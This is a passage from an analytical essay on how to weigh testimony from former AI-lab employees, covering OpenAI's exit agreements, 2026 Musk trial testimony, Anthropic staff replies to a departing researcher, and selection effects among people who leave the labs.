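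Where the signers worked also matters. Those who never worked at the lab are mostly judging its public statements and actions, so their agreement adds almost nothing to what people inside it observed. If they complain that the lab weakened a published safety policy, a reader can compare the old and new versions, regardless of how many people signed.

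## Looking for confirmation outside the group

Like a published policy, some other evidence about the labs would be just as good if none of the former employees had ever met. From strongest to weakest, the main kinds are:

1. Documents made at the time, such as contracts, emails and access logs. Nobody can change the wording of a signed contract by talking about it years later.
2. Admissions by the company. Its managers are in a position to know what it did, and they seldom confess to misconduct that never happened.
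3. Sworn evidence from people whose interests differ from the critics'. They can go to prison for lying, and the other side's lawyers can question them.
4. Critics with no known tie to the network. A shared outlook is a poor explanation for their agreement, though they can still be wrong.

This order has exceptions, because people sometimes write documents to win an argument. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), a railroad wanted to use a statement that its train driver had given a company official two days after a crossing accident. The US Supreme Court refused to treat the statement as a routine business record because its main use was in litigation, not in running trains. OpenAI's exit contracts were routine records that it used whenever somebody left. Sutskever's 2023 memo about Altman also dates from the time of the events, but he wrote it to help the directors decide whether to dismiss Altman,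 so it is closer to testimony.

### Why admissions persuade, and when they don't

Suppose a company that skipped a safety test would admit it with probability 0.2, a company that ran the test would say it had skipped it with probability 0.002, and both would otherwise deny skipping it. An admission then has a likelihood ratio of 100 in favor of the test having been skipped. A denial has a ratio of 0.8/0.998, or about 0.8, so it lowers the odds only slightly, because a company would probably deny skipping the test either way.

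Microsoft's denial that it had tested GPT-4 in India was therefore weak evidence, and its later reversal was strong evidence. The reversal also came earlier than coverage of the New Yorker's 2026 investigation suggests. Senator Warren's office (2024) published a letter to Altman that August which already mentions it.

American courts generally exclude hearsay, but if a speaker is unavailable to testify, they may admit a statement so damaging to her own interests that a reasonable person would have made it only if she believed it. In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court limited this exception to the parts of a statement that damage the speaker. Police had found 19 kilograms of cocaine in Reginald Harris's rented car, and Harris told an agent that he was delivering it for a man called Williamson. Admitting that he knew about the cocaine hurt Harris, but naming a more important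 criminal might have earned him a lighter sentence. The Court reasoned that a self-serving remark doesn't become reliable just because the speaker made it alongside a confession.

An admission also deserves little extra trust if it does the company no harm, and a lab may even profit from saying that AI is dangerous. The Decoder reported that Sacks had accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", or using exaggerated warnings to get rules that would hurt start-ups. Albergotti (2026) suggests a different commercial motive in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, which is that a race to spend billions on ever bigger models may be a poor sales pitch.

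Anthropic listed the end of humanity among the risk factors in its stock-market filing of October 2026, according to a headline on Fortune's *Dario Amodei* page. Companies that sell shares have a legal reason to list remote dangers, because a warning makes it harder for investors to sue later, so the listing is less of a confession than it sounds. A skipped safety test on the list would be much more surprising. When a lab agrees with its critics, it therefore matters a great deal whether it agrees about the technology or about its own conduct.

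### The exit agreements

The former employees' claim about OpenAI's exit agreements probably has better outside confirmation than any of their others. In *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*, published by Vox on May 17, 2024, Piper (2024) reported that she had seen the agreement OpenAI gave to departing staff. It barred them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives, and even from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or signed and broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, the shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo had publicly confirmed that he gave up his equity by refusing. At this point readers had one named witness and the account of a journalist who had seen the agreement.

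OpenAI first replied that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Piper's sources close to the company thought this was a change of policy. She asked the spokesperson whether it was, and the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality". The next day Altman conceded on X that the exit documents had contained a provision about "potential equity cancellation". He apologised, repeated that the company had never used the provision, and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have."

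Altman's post contained both kinds of statement that the Court separated in *Williamson*. His admission that the provision existed deserves a lot of trust because it embarrassed him and the company, but his denial that he had known about it needs separate evidence because it protected him.

Vox published the documents on May 22. A separation letter signed by Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, required staff to "sign a release of claims agreement within 60 days" to keep their vested equity. In two cases the paperwork expired after only seven days, and when one employee asked for two more weeks, a company representative emailed that not signing "could impact your equity".

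Another former employee refused to sign and consulted a lawyer. The company then stopped warning him that it could cancel his equity and told him that he would be shut out of future sales of shares. OpenAI is private, so staff can usually sell their shares only when it arranges a sale. The company could have carried out this second threat and still truthfully said that it had never taken back anyone's equity. A spokesperson told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell and that OpenAI did not expect this to change.

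Former employees had given Vox the documents, so the public still depended on the group for access to them. But the group had not written them, and OpenAI apologised for the terms instead of disputing that the documents were genuine. After that, it hardly mattered how many former employees remembered the same clause.

The documents are less decisive about what Altman knew. He had signed the incorporation papers, dated April 10, 2023, of the company that holds OpenAI's equity. They contained several clauses allowing that company to cancel vested equity. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* took the leaked documents as a sign that he did know. The documents prove that he had the chance to know, but some chief executives sign long papers drafted by lawyers without reading them. Kwon told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that "the team" had noticed it about a month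 earlier, so at least some people at OpenAI knew about the problem before Vox reported it.

Todor Markov, who by then worked for Anthropic, went further in a court declaration attached to the former employees' 2025 brief. Fortune (2025) quoted him as saying that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about what Altman knew of the company's practices. Markov could have heard what Altman told staff, but unless somebody had told him what Altman knew, he had to infer that it was a lie, much as readers of the documents did.

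CNBC (2024) saw the memo that OpenAI sent to former employees on May 23. In it, the company acknowledged that it might have told them they had to accept a non-disparagement clause to keep their equity, and promised not to cancel anyone's equity or enforce the clause. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that the release covered most former staff, but not those whose agreements also stopped OpenAI from disparaging them. The release also amounts to an admission that OpenAI had demanded these promises, since otherwise it would have had no need to release anyone from them.

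In July the law firm KKC publicised an anonymous complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American stock-market regulator, in *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024). The complaint alleged that the agreements illegally discouraged staff from reporting to the authorities. It raised a new legal question but may not have added a new witness, because the people who made it could be the same ones who had talked to Vox.

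Kwon then wrote to five senators that OpenAI had voided the clauses, though NDTV noted that the pledge had exceptions. He also wrote that the company would keep its promise of computing power for safety research. That claim served OpenAI's interests, so his concession about the agreements is no reason to believe it.

The letter from Senator Warren's office mistakenly presents one man's opinion as a group's. It attributes the words "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly" to an open letter from current and former employees, but Kokotajlo had written them alone, in an email to his team within the previous four months.

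The confirmed claim is only that OpenAI demanded silence and threatened people's equity to get it. There is no sign that it ever carried out the threat, and the documents do not show that managers had a particular safety failure to hide.

### Sworn evidence from the Musk trial

At the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, a nine-person jury heard three weeks of testimony and took two hours to reject his claims. The jurors found that Musk had sued too late. They did not rule on the merits of his claims, as Fortune reporter Sharon Goldman (2026) explained in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*. The verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed the case, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The outcome is therefore no evidence either way about whether OpenAI neglected safety or Altman misled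 people.

The testimony is more useful. Invezz's *Verdict delivered, cracks exposed* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyers cited eight witnesses who had questioned Altman's honesty. The table compares six former OpenAI employees and directors whose evidence reflected badly on Altman or the company.

| Witness | What they could observe first-hand | Known contact with other witnesses | Interests |
|---|---|---|---|
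| Mira Murati, technology chief | Altman's dealings with her and other executives | Long talks with Sutskever, to whom she gave screenshots | Has her own AI start-up, but wanted Altman to stay |
| Ilya Sutskever, chief scientist and director | Altman's dealings with executives and the board | Murati, Toner and McCauley | Holds a large stake in OpenAI and founded a rival start-up |
| Helen Toner, director | What Altman told the board | Sutskever and the other directors | Voted to dismiss Altman and then lost her seat |
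| Tasha McCauley, director | What Altman told the board | Sutskever and the other directors | Voted to dismiss Altman and then resigned |
| Shivon Zilis, director | The board's reaction to the release of ChatGPT | The other directors | Works for Musk's company Neuralink and has four children with him |
| Rosie Campbell, safety researcher | Changes in the safety teams, including her own | Signed the 2025 brief with other former employees | Opposed the restructuring, but had once signed a letter asking for Altman's return |

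Murati, Sutskever, Toner and McCauley did not reach their conclusions about Altman separately. Sutskever testified that he had discussed removing Altman with Murati "for a long time" (Reuters, *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof*, 2026). Toner testified that the decision to dismiss Altman began partly when Sutskever confided his concerns (Click2Houston, 2026). McCauley said Sutskever had emailed her about "dozens of pages of examples" of trouble caused by Altman's behaviour or lies (Business Insider, *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*).

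This is more than an opportunity to confer, so by the Canadian courts' standard it is fair to ask what each of them believed before those conversations. For Murati, there is some evidence in a 2022 memo, produced by Musk's side, in which she criticised how Altman led the company. But Sutskever had been thinking about removing Altman since at least November 2022, and nobody has published the date when he and Murati began to discuss it. The memo would rule out his influence only if she wrote it before that date. It also matters whether she complained in it about dishonesty or only about what she called "constant panic".

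The four witnesses still observed different things. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports that Murati testified that Altman told different people opposite things and was at times deceptive with her, which she could know without Sutskever telling her. McCauley testified that the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", according to Piedmont Exedra, and a director can find out for herself that a chief executive's reports don't match events. So Murati and McCauley may well support each other on whether Altman was generally candid. But when McCauley described how Altman treated his executives, she was mostly repeating what executives had told the board.

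McCauley testified that Altman had wrongly claimed that OpenAI's legal department saw no need for a safety review of GPT-4 Turbo. By Keach Hagey's account, Altman had said this to Murati, who asked the company's top lawyer and learned that the lawyer had not said so. Sutskever then included Murati's screenshots in his memo to the directors. McCauley's oath is a reason to believe that she honestly reported what she had learned, but only Murati and the lawyer could settle the matter as witnesses. The messages themselves would be even better evidence, and it would not matter who had collected them, as long as nobody had left out messages more favorable to Altman.

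Neither Murati nor Sutskever has a known tie to effective altruism, unlike Toner and McCauley, whom Semafor counted among the directors close to the movement. Their interests also make their criticism harder to dismiss. Sutskever testified that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion, so evidence that lowered the company's value by 1% would have cost him $70 million. But he now competes with OpenAI, and he took part in the dismissal he was defending and later said he regretted it.

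Murati is probably the most useful outside witness of the six. She also competes with OpenAI, but she testified that she wanted Altman to remain chief executive and pressed the directors to justify his dismissal more fully. A witness campaigning against Altman would have had good reason to leave that out.

Zilis has an unusually strong interest in helping Musk. She testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" that ChatGPT had been released without any communication with it. The other directors would know whether this is true, so a reader can ask them instead of weighing her interest.

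Campbell made two concessions that did not help the side that called her. She agreed that OpenAI probably had a better approach to safety than Musk's own AI company, xAI. She also said the model Microsoft tested in India had not itself posed a huge risk, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. But she argued that a company should get used to following its safety process before its models become more powerful. These concessions are a good sign that she was not just saying whatever would hurt OpenAI. They also limit what her evidence proves, since a company can break a safety rule without endangering anyone.

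Altman denied the accusations under oath. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* quotes him as saying there had been "misunderstandings" and "I was not trying to deceive the board." He risked the same penalty for perjury as his accusers, but he had strong reasons to deny the accusations whether or not they were true.

Most of this evidence was about Altman's honesty with his colleagues. That is relevant to whether outsiders should accept his assurances about safety, but a lab can be careful or reckless whether or not its chief executive is honest. On the narrower question of whether OpenAI neglected safety, the trial added little from people who saw the events beyond Campbell's account of the closed teams and the Turbo story.

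### When Anthropic agreed with Coxon

Jacob Coxon got an unusually quick response from people still working at Anthropic, the company he had just left. The day after Coxon resigned in September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, wrote that "Jacob is correct here". Two colleagues, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", according to paddo. On September 13, Dario Amodei, the chief executive, told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him."

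Whether Hubinger's reply counts as outside confirmation depends on which of Coxon's claims is at issue. Coxon wrote that people who build AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone, and Hubinger replied that "we really do earnestly believe" this. Hubinger can confirm that claim as an insider, because he knows his own opinion and works with many of the colleagues Coxon was describing. Sharing their outlook doesn't weaken his confirmation, since that outlook is what Coxon was reporting.

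Hubinger's reply is much weaker evidence that AI could kill everyone. He had already called himself "very worried about alignment in the future" in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which he posted in November 2025 under his forum name, evhub (2025), although he thought most current models were pretty well aligned. He adapted the post from a document he had written for colleagues at Anthropic. Coxon had not yet joined the company, so he is unlikely to have given Hubinger the idea. But by Barnett's test of dependence, Hubinger's agreement adds almost nothing on this point, since anyone who had read the post could have predicted it. Hubinger also thanks Marks and Benton in the post for discussions and comments, so the three researchers had been talking about the subject for nearly a year before they all agreed with Coxon.

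Neither Hubinger nor Amodei agreed with Coxon's most serious accusation, that neither company was acting responsibly. Their agreement would have been excellent evidence, because it would have harmed their employer and themselves. Hubinger thought Anthropic was "trying its best", and the company told CBS that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry".

Amodei did not specify, in the words paddo quotes, which parts of the thread he accepted. His other statements that week were about danger and pace. He told CBS News that the speed of progress was a "warning sign that we need to slow down" (*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI*, 2026). In an essay published the same day, he wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", whereas Coxon had suggested that a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary. As paddo observes,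 the two men agreed about the problem but not about how to address it.

Agreeing about the diagnosis may also have been in Amodei's interest. Anthropic presents itself as the lab that takes the danger seriously, and like its rivals it has reason to welcome a slowdown that binds everyone. If Amodei had called Coxon a crank, he would also have been contradicting his own head of alignment science. He would therefore probably have said something similar whether or not Anthropic was behaving responsibly, though none of this suggests that he was insincere.

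Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence, and was "not clearly on track" to get one, is stronger evidence. It embarrassed his employer and concerned work that he leads. A sceptic could fairly reply that it also supports giving alignment research more money and staff. But Hubinger would know if such a plan existed, and it would be odd for him to deny having one.

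Almost all of these replies came from Anthropic, but Coxon made most of his observations at OpenAI. People at Anthropic can't confirm those unless they worked at OpenAI too. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that "this is a time that calls for extreme caution", and two members of its safety staff recommended that the labs slow down, but these statements don't confirm or deny anything about the company. OpenAI declined to comment to three news outlets.

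### Critics from other backgrounds

Former employees who worry about something other than catastrophe can show whether complaints about the labs come only from people who fear one. Suchir Balaji and Zoë Hitzig, both former OpenAI researchers, are the clearest examples.

Balaji spent nearly four years at OpenAI, where he helped gather internet text to train its models. In October 2024 he told the New York Times that the company had broken copyright law by using that material without permission, and that its chatbots would damage the businesses that produced it. Hitzig, an economist, resigned from OpenAI in February 2026 as it began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. She wrote in a New York Times essay that users had told the chatbot about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs, and that advertising would give the company a strong incentive to exploit what it knew about them.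 She compared this to how Facebook gradually abandoned its early privacy promises.

Neither Balaji nor Hitzig has a known tie to effective altruism or the rationalists. This may only mean that nobody has published one, since effective altruism keeps no membership list. For example, nobody outside Coxon's circle seems to have discussed his possible award from the Good Ventures Foundation until he was famous. Balaji's and Hitzig's complaints are probably better evidence of their independence, because someone driven by fear of superintelligence would be unlikely to resign over advertisements.

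But Balaji and Hitzig knew some of the people who signed the letters. Balaji co-wrote the 2021 paper on WebGPT, an OpenAI model that could search the web, with Jacob Hilton, William Saunders, Gretchen Krueger and Jeffrey Wu, who all later signed at least one of the joint documents. Hitzig and Steven Adler are listed first on a 2024 paper about how people could prove online that they are human. Anyone who treated co-authorship as a sign of coordination would have to add both Balaji and Hitzig to the network.

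The dates and subjects make such influence unlikely. Adler left OpenAI in 2024, more than a year before it tested the advertisements that Hitzig objected to, so he could not have been her source for what the company did in 2026. Balaji's complaint about copyright came from his own work with the data, and none of the three joint documents mentions the subject.

OpenAI itself conceded part of what Balaji said. In evidence to a House of Lords committee that became public in January 2024, it said that training leading AI models without copyrighted material would be impossible. It had a motive to say this, because it wanted lawmakers to allow the practice, which it maintained was already legal. Balaji's testimony about the data was therefore hardly in dispute. His conclusion that using the data was illegal was a legal opinion, and a judge is a better authority on that than a researcher. He died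 in November 2024, about a week after lawyers for the New York Times named him in the newspaper's lawsuit against OpenAI as someone likely to have relevant documents. Those documents could still be useful, but nobody can question him about them.

Timnit Gebru's case is even harder to attribute to the network. She co-led an AI ethics team at Google until December 2020, when she left in a dispute over a paper about the harms of large language models. Google said she had resigned, but she said it had fired her. She has since attacked effective altruism for distracting people from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and the exploitation of workers. She and Kokotajlo both think AI companies put profit first, but she rejects much of his reason for worrying about it.

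These critics give some support to the broad claim that people who work at AI companies sometimes see commercial interests override other commitments. They have different backgrounds and fears, so the pattern can't be only a product of one movement's ideas. But the same claim is true of many industries, and it was never very controversial.

Balaji and Hitzig add almost no evidence for a specific claim such as that OpenAI released a model before its safety tests had finished. A company that takes copyrighted text or sells advertisements might still test its models thoroughly. Hitzig would be a valuable new witness to how OpenAI treats its tests if she had written that managers cut short a safety review to get the advertisements out on time, but her complaint was about what the company might do with people's secrets.

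## Allowing for the people who stayed silent or left content

Balaji, Hitzig and Gebru raised different concerns from Kokotajlo's, but the public knows of all four because they criticised a company they had left. Anyone who searches for critical former employees will find people who agree that something was wrong, so their agreement is partly a result of the search. This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises because some people are more likely than others to be heard. It can mislead a listener even if every critic is honest, accurate and independent of the others.

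### Twenty voices from two hundred leavers

Suppose 200 people leave a lab (all numbers here are invented). Twenty of them are alarmed about safety, and 15 of those twenty say so publicly. Of the 180 who are not alarmed, only 5 say so publicly. The public hears from 20 former employees, and three-quarters of them are alarmed, although only a tenth of those who left are.

The odds that a speaker is alarmed equal the odds that a leaver is alarmed, multiplied by how many times more likely alarmed leavers are to speak than other leavers. The odds among leavers are 20 to 180, or 1 to 9. Alarmed leavers speak 75% of the time and the others 2.8% of the time, so the multiplier is 27 and the odds among speakers are 3 to 1. Alarmed people can be overrepresented among speakers without anyone arranging it, because people who were content at work have little reason to say so publicly, and few newspapers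 would report it if they did.

But contracts, equity and fear can also make alarmed people less likely to speak than contented ones, and then the public record understates how common alarm is. The table shows three invented labs. In each, 200 people left and 20 of them spoke publicly, 15 alarmed and 5 not.

| Alarmed leavers | Share of them who speak | Share of other leavers who speak | How the voices compare with the leavers |
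|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (10%) | 75% | 2.8% | Far more alarmed |
| 150 (75%) | 10% | 10% | Equally alarmed |
| 180 (90%) | 8.3% | 25% | Less alarmed |

A reader who has heard only from the 20 people who spoke out cannot tell which of these labs she is reading about. She would need to know how many people left and why, including those who have said nothing.

How much the silent or contented people matter depends on the claim. Those who chose to speak out are poor evidence for a claim about a proportion, such as "Most of the safety staff have lost confidence in the managers." But one person who was responsible for a test can establish that the lab skipped it, and 180 contented colleagues who weren't involved in the test are no evidence against her.

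Even then, the number of leavers matters somewhat, because a large enough group will contain a few people who are wrong. Suppose 1% of the people who leave a careful lab would publicly accuse it, each deciding separately. The chance of thirteen or more critics would be less than one in a million if 200 people had left, but about 96% if 2,000 had.

### Why alarmed people might say nothing

AIWI, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, cites a LessWrong post for the claim that OpenAI's exit agreements had bound more than 500 former employees not to criticise the company. The seven former OpenAI employees who signed the Right to Warn letter would equal about 1.4% of that number. OpenAI said in May 2024 that it was releasing most former staff from this obligation, so the agreements better explain why people stayed silent before then than why they have stayed silent since.

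Other reasons for silence have lasted longer. Most OpenAI staff work "at will", so the company can dismiss them at any time, and a dismissal could cost them large future payouts. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* adds that the company's channel for reporting concerns runs through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company. AIWI lists a February 2026 report that OpenAI's security team had used a version of ChatGPT with access to internal Slack messages, emails and documents to work out which employees could have leaked stories to the press.

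OpenAI's firing of Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Balesni in October 2026 may have made people more cautious. The three wrote that they feared OpenAI's statements about their firing had discouraged open disagreement over safety, Chan reported. OpenAI says it did not fire them for speaking out. Even if that is true, colleagues who believe otherwise will still be careful about what they say.

If a company deters its staff from speaking out, the silence of most of them is only weak evidence in its favor. Suppose twenty colleagues were well placed to know about a skipped safety test, and each would speak out with probability 0.1 if the test had been skipped and 0.01 if it had not. One colleague's silence then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.99, or about 0.91. If they all decide independently, the silence of all twenty reduces the odds that the test was skipped to about a seventh of what they were.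 But if contracts and fear reduce both probabilities to a tenth of those values, the same silence reduces the odds only to about five-sixths of what they were.

AIWI offers some evidence that fear pushes people towards anonymity. Over a period of about a year, it found sixteen cases of insiders at AI and technology companies raising concerns anonymously through journalists, compared with six named cases spread over many more years. AIWI also selected these 22 cases from more than 70. It reports that every named case led to some change at the company, but people are more likely to remember a complaint that changed something. Readers also can't tell whether the same few insiders were behind several of the anonymous reports, six of which concerned OpenAI.

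### How many people leave, and why

The labs presumably ask departing staff why they are leaving, but none seems to have published the answers. The available figures come from firms that track careers. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* reports data from one, the venture capital firm SignalFire. Of the people OpenAI hired between 2021 and early 2023, 67% were still there two years later, compared with 80% at Anthropic, 78% at Google DeepMind and 64% at Meta.

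OpenAI's figure implies that about 18% of these people left each year. SignalFire's *State of Talent Report* (2026) puts the yearly rate among engineers at twelve large technology companies at about 9%, which would leave 83% after two years. Anthropic and DeepMind look fairly ordinary by that standard, while OpenAI loses people about twice as fast. But the labs' figures cover recent hires of all kinds, who may leave sooner than established engineers. Meta also lost people faster than OpenAI did, so turnover is a poor measure of alarm about safety.

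It is still useful for estimating how many people could have spoken. OpenAI had more than 3,000 employees by mid-2025. If 18% left in a year, that would be about 540 people. Only 20 current and former employees from all the labs signed the three joint documents of 2024 and 2025 by name. The vocal critics are a small minority of leavers, as they would be at all three invented labs in the table.

Many of those 540 would have been recruiters or sales staff who never saw a safety decision. The safety staff alone are a better comparison, and the only count of them is Kokotajlo's estimate that about 14 of roughly 30 had left by August 2024. At OpenAI's usual rate, a group that size would have lost about four people in eight months. If he chose fairly whom to count, something made safety staff more likely to leave than their colleagues. The cause could have been alarm, the closure of the superalignment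 team or a good offer from Anthropic. Kokotajlo told Sharon Goldman that nobody had coordinated the departures and that people were "individually giving up".

Where people go next doesn't prove why they left. Fortune (2025) reported SignalFire's finding that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse. SignalFire's researchers partly attributed this to Anthropic being "the hot new startup", though its reputation for caution might also help explain it.

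The newest figures come from *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, August 2026), which reports an analysis by the data company Zeki of 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. DeepMind was hiring about two researchers or engineers for each one who left, down from twelve in 2023. In 2025 the ratio was 5.7 at OpenAI and 22 at Anthropic. These ratios depend more on growth than on discontent, because a company that doubles in size will have many arrivals for each departure even if its staff are unhappy. Of the people who had left DeepMind in the past year, 60% went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI, so they probably did not think that building frontier AI was itself reckless.

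Five current and former DeepMind employees gave Nolan reasons for the departures, including cash offers from rivals, low morale, frustration at Google's place in the AI race, and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they went public, but not safety. One former engineer complained that people who had joined a research lab "were asked to build products for Google". The engineer was concerned about the effect on research, whereas Leike objected to a similar change at OpenAI on safety grounds. Five people talking to a reporter about recruitment are not a representative sample, though.

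A good survey could fill the gap. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) covered a government-commissioned report on the worries of lab staff. The report's co-author said the level of concern was "difficult to overstate", which describes how worried some employees were but doesn't give the share who were worried. AIWI has run an anonymous survey with Coventry University about what stops staff at six companies from speaking up. It has promised a report but doesn't seem to have published one. Respondents volunteer and can skip any question, so the results may lean towards people with complaints.

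### Former employees who speak well of a lab

Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who helped build OpenAI's coding agent Codex, left in mid-2025 after about a year. Three weeks later he posted *Reflections on OpenAI* on his own website. He wrote that safety was "more of a thing than you might guess" from reading Zvi or LessWrong, that many people worked on it, and that everyone he had met was trying to do the right thing. He attributed about 70% of OpenAI's leadership departures to growth so fast that the leaders' jobs had changed completely.

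French-Owen should face the same questions as the critics about what he saw. He joined in May 2024, the month Sutskever and Leike left, so he cannot contradict them about what happened before then. He calls his account "my little window" into a big company, and describes a secretive place where some internal discussions were open only to certain staff. He knows most about Codex, which his team built and launched in seven weeks, often working until midnight. His long account of that launch doesn't mention a safety review, but he was writing about engineering, so this is weak evidence that there wasn't one.

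French-Owen's earlier outlook matters too. He writes that he joined to learn how models are trained, work with good people and launch a great product. An engineer with those aims could fail to notice that a test had been neglected as easily as a worried researcher could wrongly believe that one had.

French-Owen disagrees with the critics on the main point less than his tone suggests. He saw more attention to practical risks, such as hate speech, self-harm and help with biological weapons, than to theoretical ones, such as an AI that seeks power. Leike's team was concerned with the theoretical risks, and French-Owen agrees that these were "not the focus". He also thinks OpenAI should publish much more of its safety work. These concessions are probably the best evidence in his essay, because he is generally warm about the company.

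French-Owen doesn't say whether he kept any equity in OpenAI. He says the work may draw him back, and he thanks Greg Brockman, the company's president, among others, for giving him a chance. None of this suggests that he is insincere, but people would ask about such ties if a critic had thanked Yudkowsky and hoped to work for his institute. Financial stakes raise the same question. At the 2026 trial, Musk's lawyers wanted to treat Sutskever as a hostile witness, one likely to favour the other side, because of his stake in OpenAI. The judge refused, but gave the lawyers for both sides extra leeway in questioning him, according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*.

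Other leavers are harder to classify. Joshua Achiam, who had worked on safety and policy at OpenAI, left in July 2026 after nearly nine years. AInauten's *OpenAI’s Chief Futurist Is Leaving the Company* (2026), which summarises a Wired story, reports that he told staff no single incident had caused his departure. It nonetheless presents his exit as part of a pattern of safety staff leaving. That is fair if the pattern is only a count of departures, but he made no complaint. He was far better placed than French-Owen to judge OpenAI's safety work, but his remark is consistent with either contentment or a gradual loss of confidence, so his reasons should be treated as unknown until he says more.

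Hubinger's public agreement with Coxon shows that people who stay are not necessarily content. Kokotajlo warned Sharon Goldman that the majority's opinion and employees' incentives influence what seems reasonable inside a lab. If he is right, people who stay may come to think well of their employer for reasons unrelated to its safety work.

### The letter that almost everyone signed

The largest statement of support for a lab's leadership dates from November 2023. Within days of Altman's dismissal, at least 725 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees (94%) had signed a letter threatening to quit unless the board reinstated him, according to Good Morning America's *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to leave after Sam Altman ousted* (2023). They also demanded that the directors resign and told them "you are incapable of overseeing OpenAI", according to Fox Business' *OpenAI's employees revolt,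 threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns*. A defender of Altman might contrast their number with the thirteen signers of 2024.

The signers shared a large financial interest. They had been about to sell shares to investors at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and Shontell (2023), in *The OpenAI saga is far from over*, judged that deal "as good as dead" without Altman. She also understood that a venture capital firm had helped draft the letter. Critics of *Pacing the Frontier* object that outside groups organised it, but this letter may also have involved an outsider, a drafter with money at stake.

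Some employees also felt pressure to sign. Aschenbrenner told Patel that he refused to sign "despite pressure to do so". According to a Business Insider report relayed by Wccftech, others felt pressured and the threat to move to Microsoft was a bluff. Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman, signed after staff spent the weekend pressing him to change sides, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023).

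The letter is weak evidence about Altman's honesty, because Sutskever signed it soon after writing his memo accusing Altman of lying. He later testified that he signed to try to save the company from destruction, as Fortune (2026) reported. Murati, who also signed, testified that Altman had undermined her, but that OpenAI had been at "catastrophic risk of falling apart", as Bensinger and Babu (2026) reported.

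Suppose that 95% of the employees who trusted Altman would have signed, and 90% of those who didn't trust him. A signature would then be weak evidence of trust, with a likelihood ratio of only 1.06. If we discount the critics' letters because the signers coordinated, knew each other or shared an interest, we have to discount this one for the same reasons. We should discount it more for financial interest, because these signers were protecting their equity while Kokotajlo was risking his.

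The letter is better evidence that the directors had lost the staff's confidence. Aschenbrenner, who did not sign and had no wish to please Altman, also thought by that Monday that the board should probably resign. He objected that the letter did not call for an independent board to replace the existing one.

He named Leike and Andrej Karpathy as the most senior of the others who had refused, and all three men had left by the time of the interview. Zvi finds it suspicious that a "huge portion" of those who refused were gone within six months. Whether that is suspicious depends on how many people refused. If it was about eight, as Patel suggested, three departures would be 38%. But the count of 725 signers leaves about 45 people who had not signed, though some may have been on leave or signed later. Three of 45 is 7%, slightly less than the 9% or so that OpenAI would normally lose from any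 group in six months at a yearly departure rate of 18%.

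## Weighing four claims from start to finish

Four claims recur in the dispute over the labs: OpenAI tied vested equity to silence; by 2024 it put products ahead of safety; in October 2026 it fired three safety researchers for speaking up; and the labs' present course could kill everyone. For each claim, an evaluator identifies the first observers, asks what they already believed and whom they had talked to, separates people who only signed a statement from those who described what they saw, looks for confirmation outside the group, and allows for the people who said nothing. The results differ too much for a single verdict on "the former employees" to fit all four claims.

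### Equity in exchange for silence

Anyone who read one of OpenAI's exit agreements saw its terms firsthand, and the public could do the same once Vox published the papers. It doesn't matter whether the former employees already believed AI was dangerous when they joined, or how often they discussed the clause afterwards, because neither could affect what the contract said. Hundreds of people signed and said nothing, but this isn't evidence against the claim, because the agreement required their silence.

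Suppose the documents and OpenAI's apology together are 1,000 times more probable if the claim is true than if it is false, which is surely too low. A reader who started at even odds would then be 99.9% confident in the claim. Now add thirteen former employees who all remember the clause but are certainly repeating one person, whose word has a likelihood ratio of 3. The probability rises to 99.97%. Thirteen independent witnesses would raise it further, but by too little to affect anyone's decision. The claim is true, and the case for it doesn't depend on whether the thirteen are independent.

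### Products ahead of safety

Nobody can observe a company's priorities directly, so the nearest thing to a first observer is someone who argued with OpenAI's leaders about them. Jan Leike is the best placed of those who have spoken. Fortune (2024) quoted his statement that he had long disagreed with the leaders about what should come first, until they "reached a breaking point". He heard their answers, and he knew what his team had asked for and what it got.

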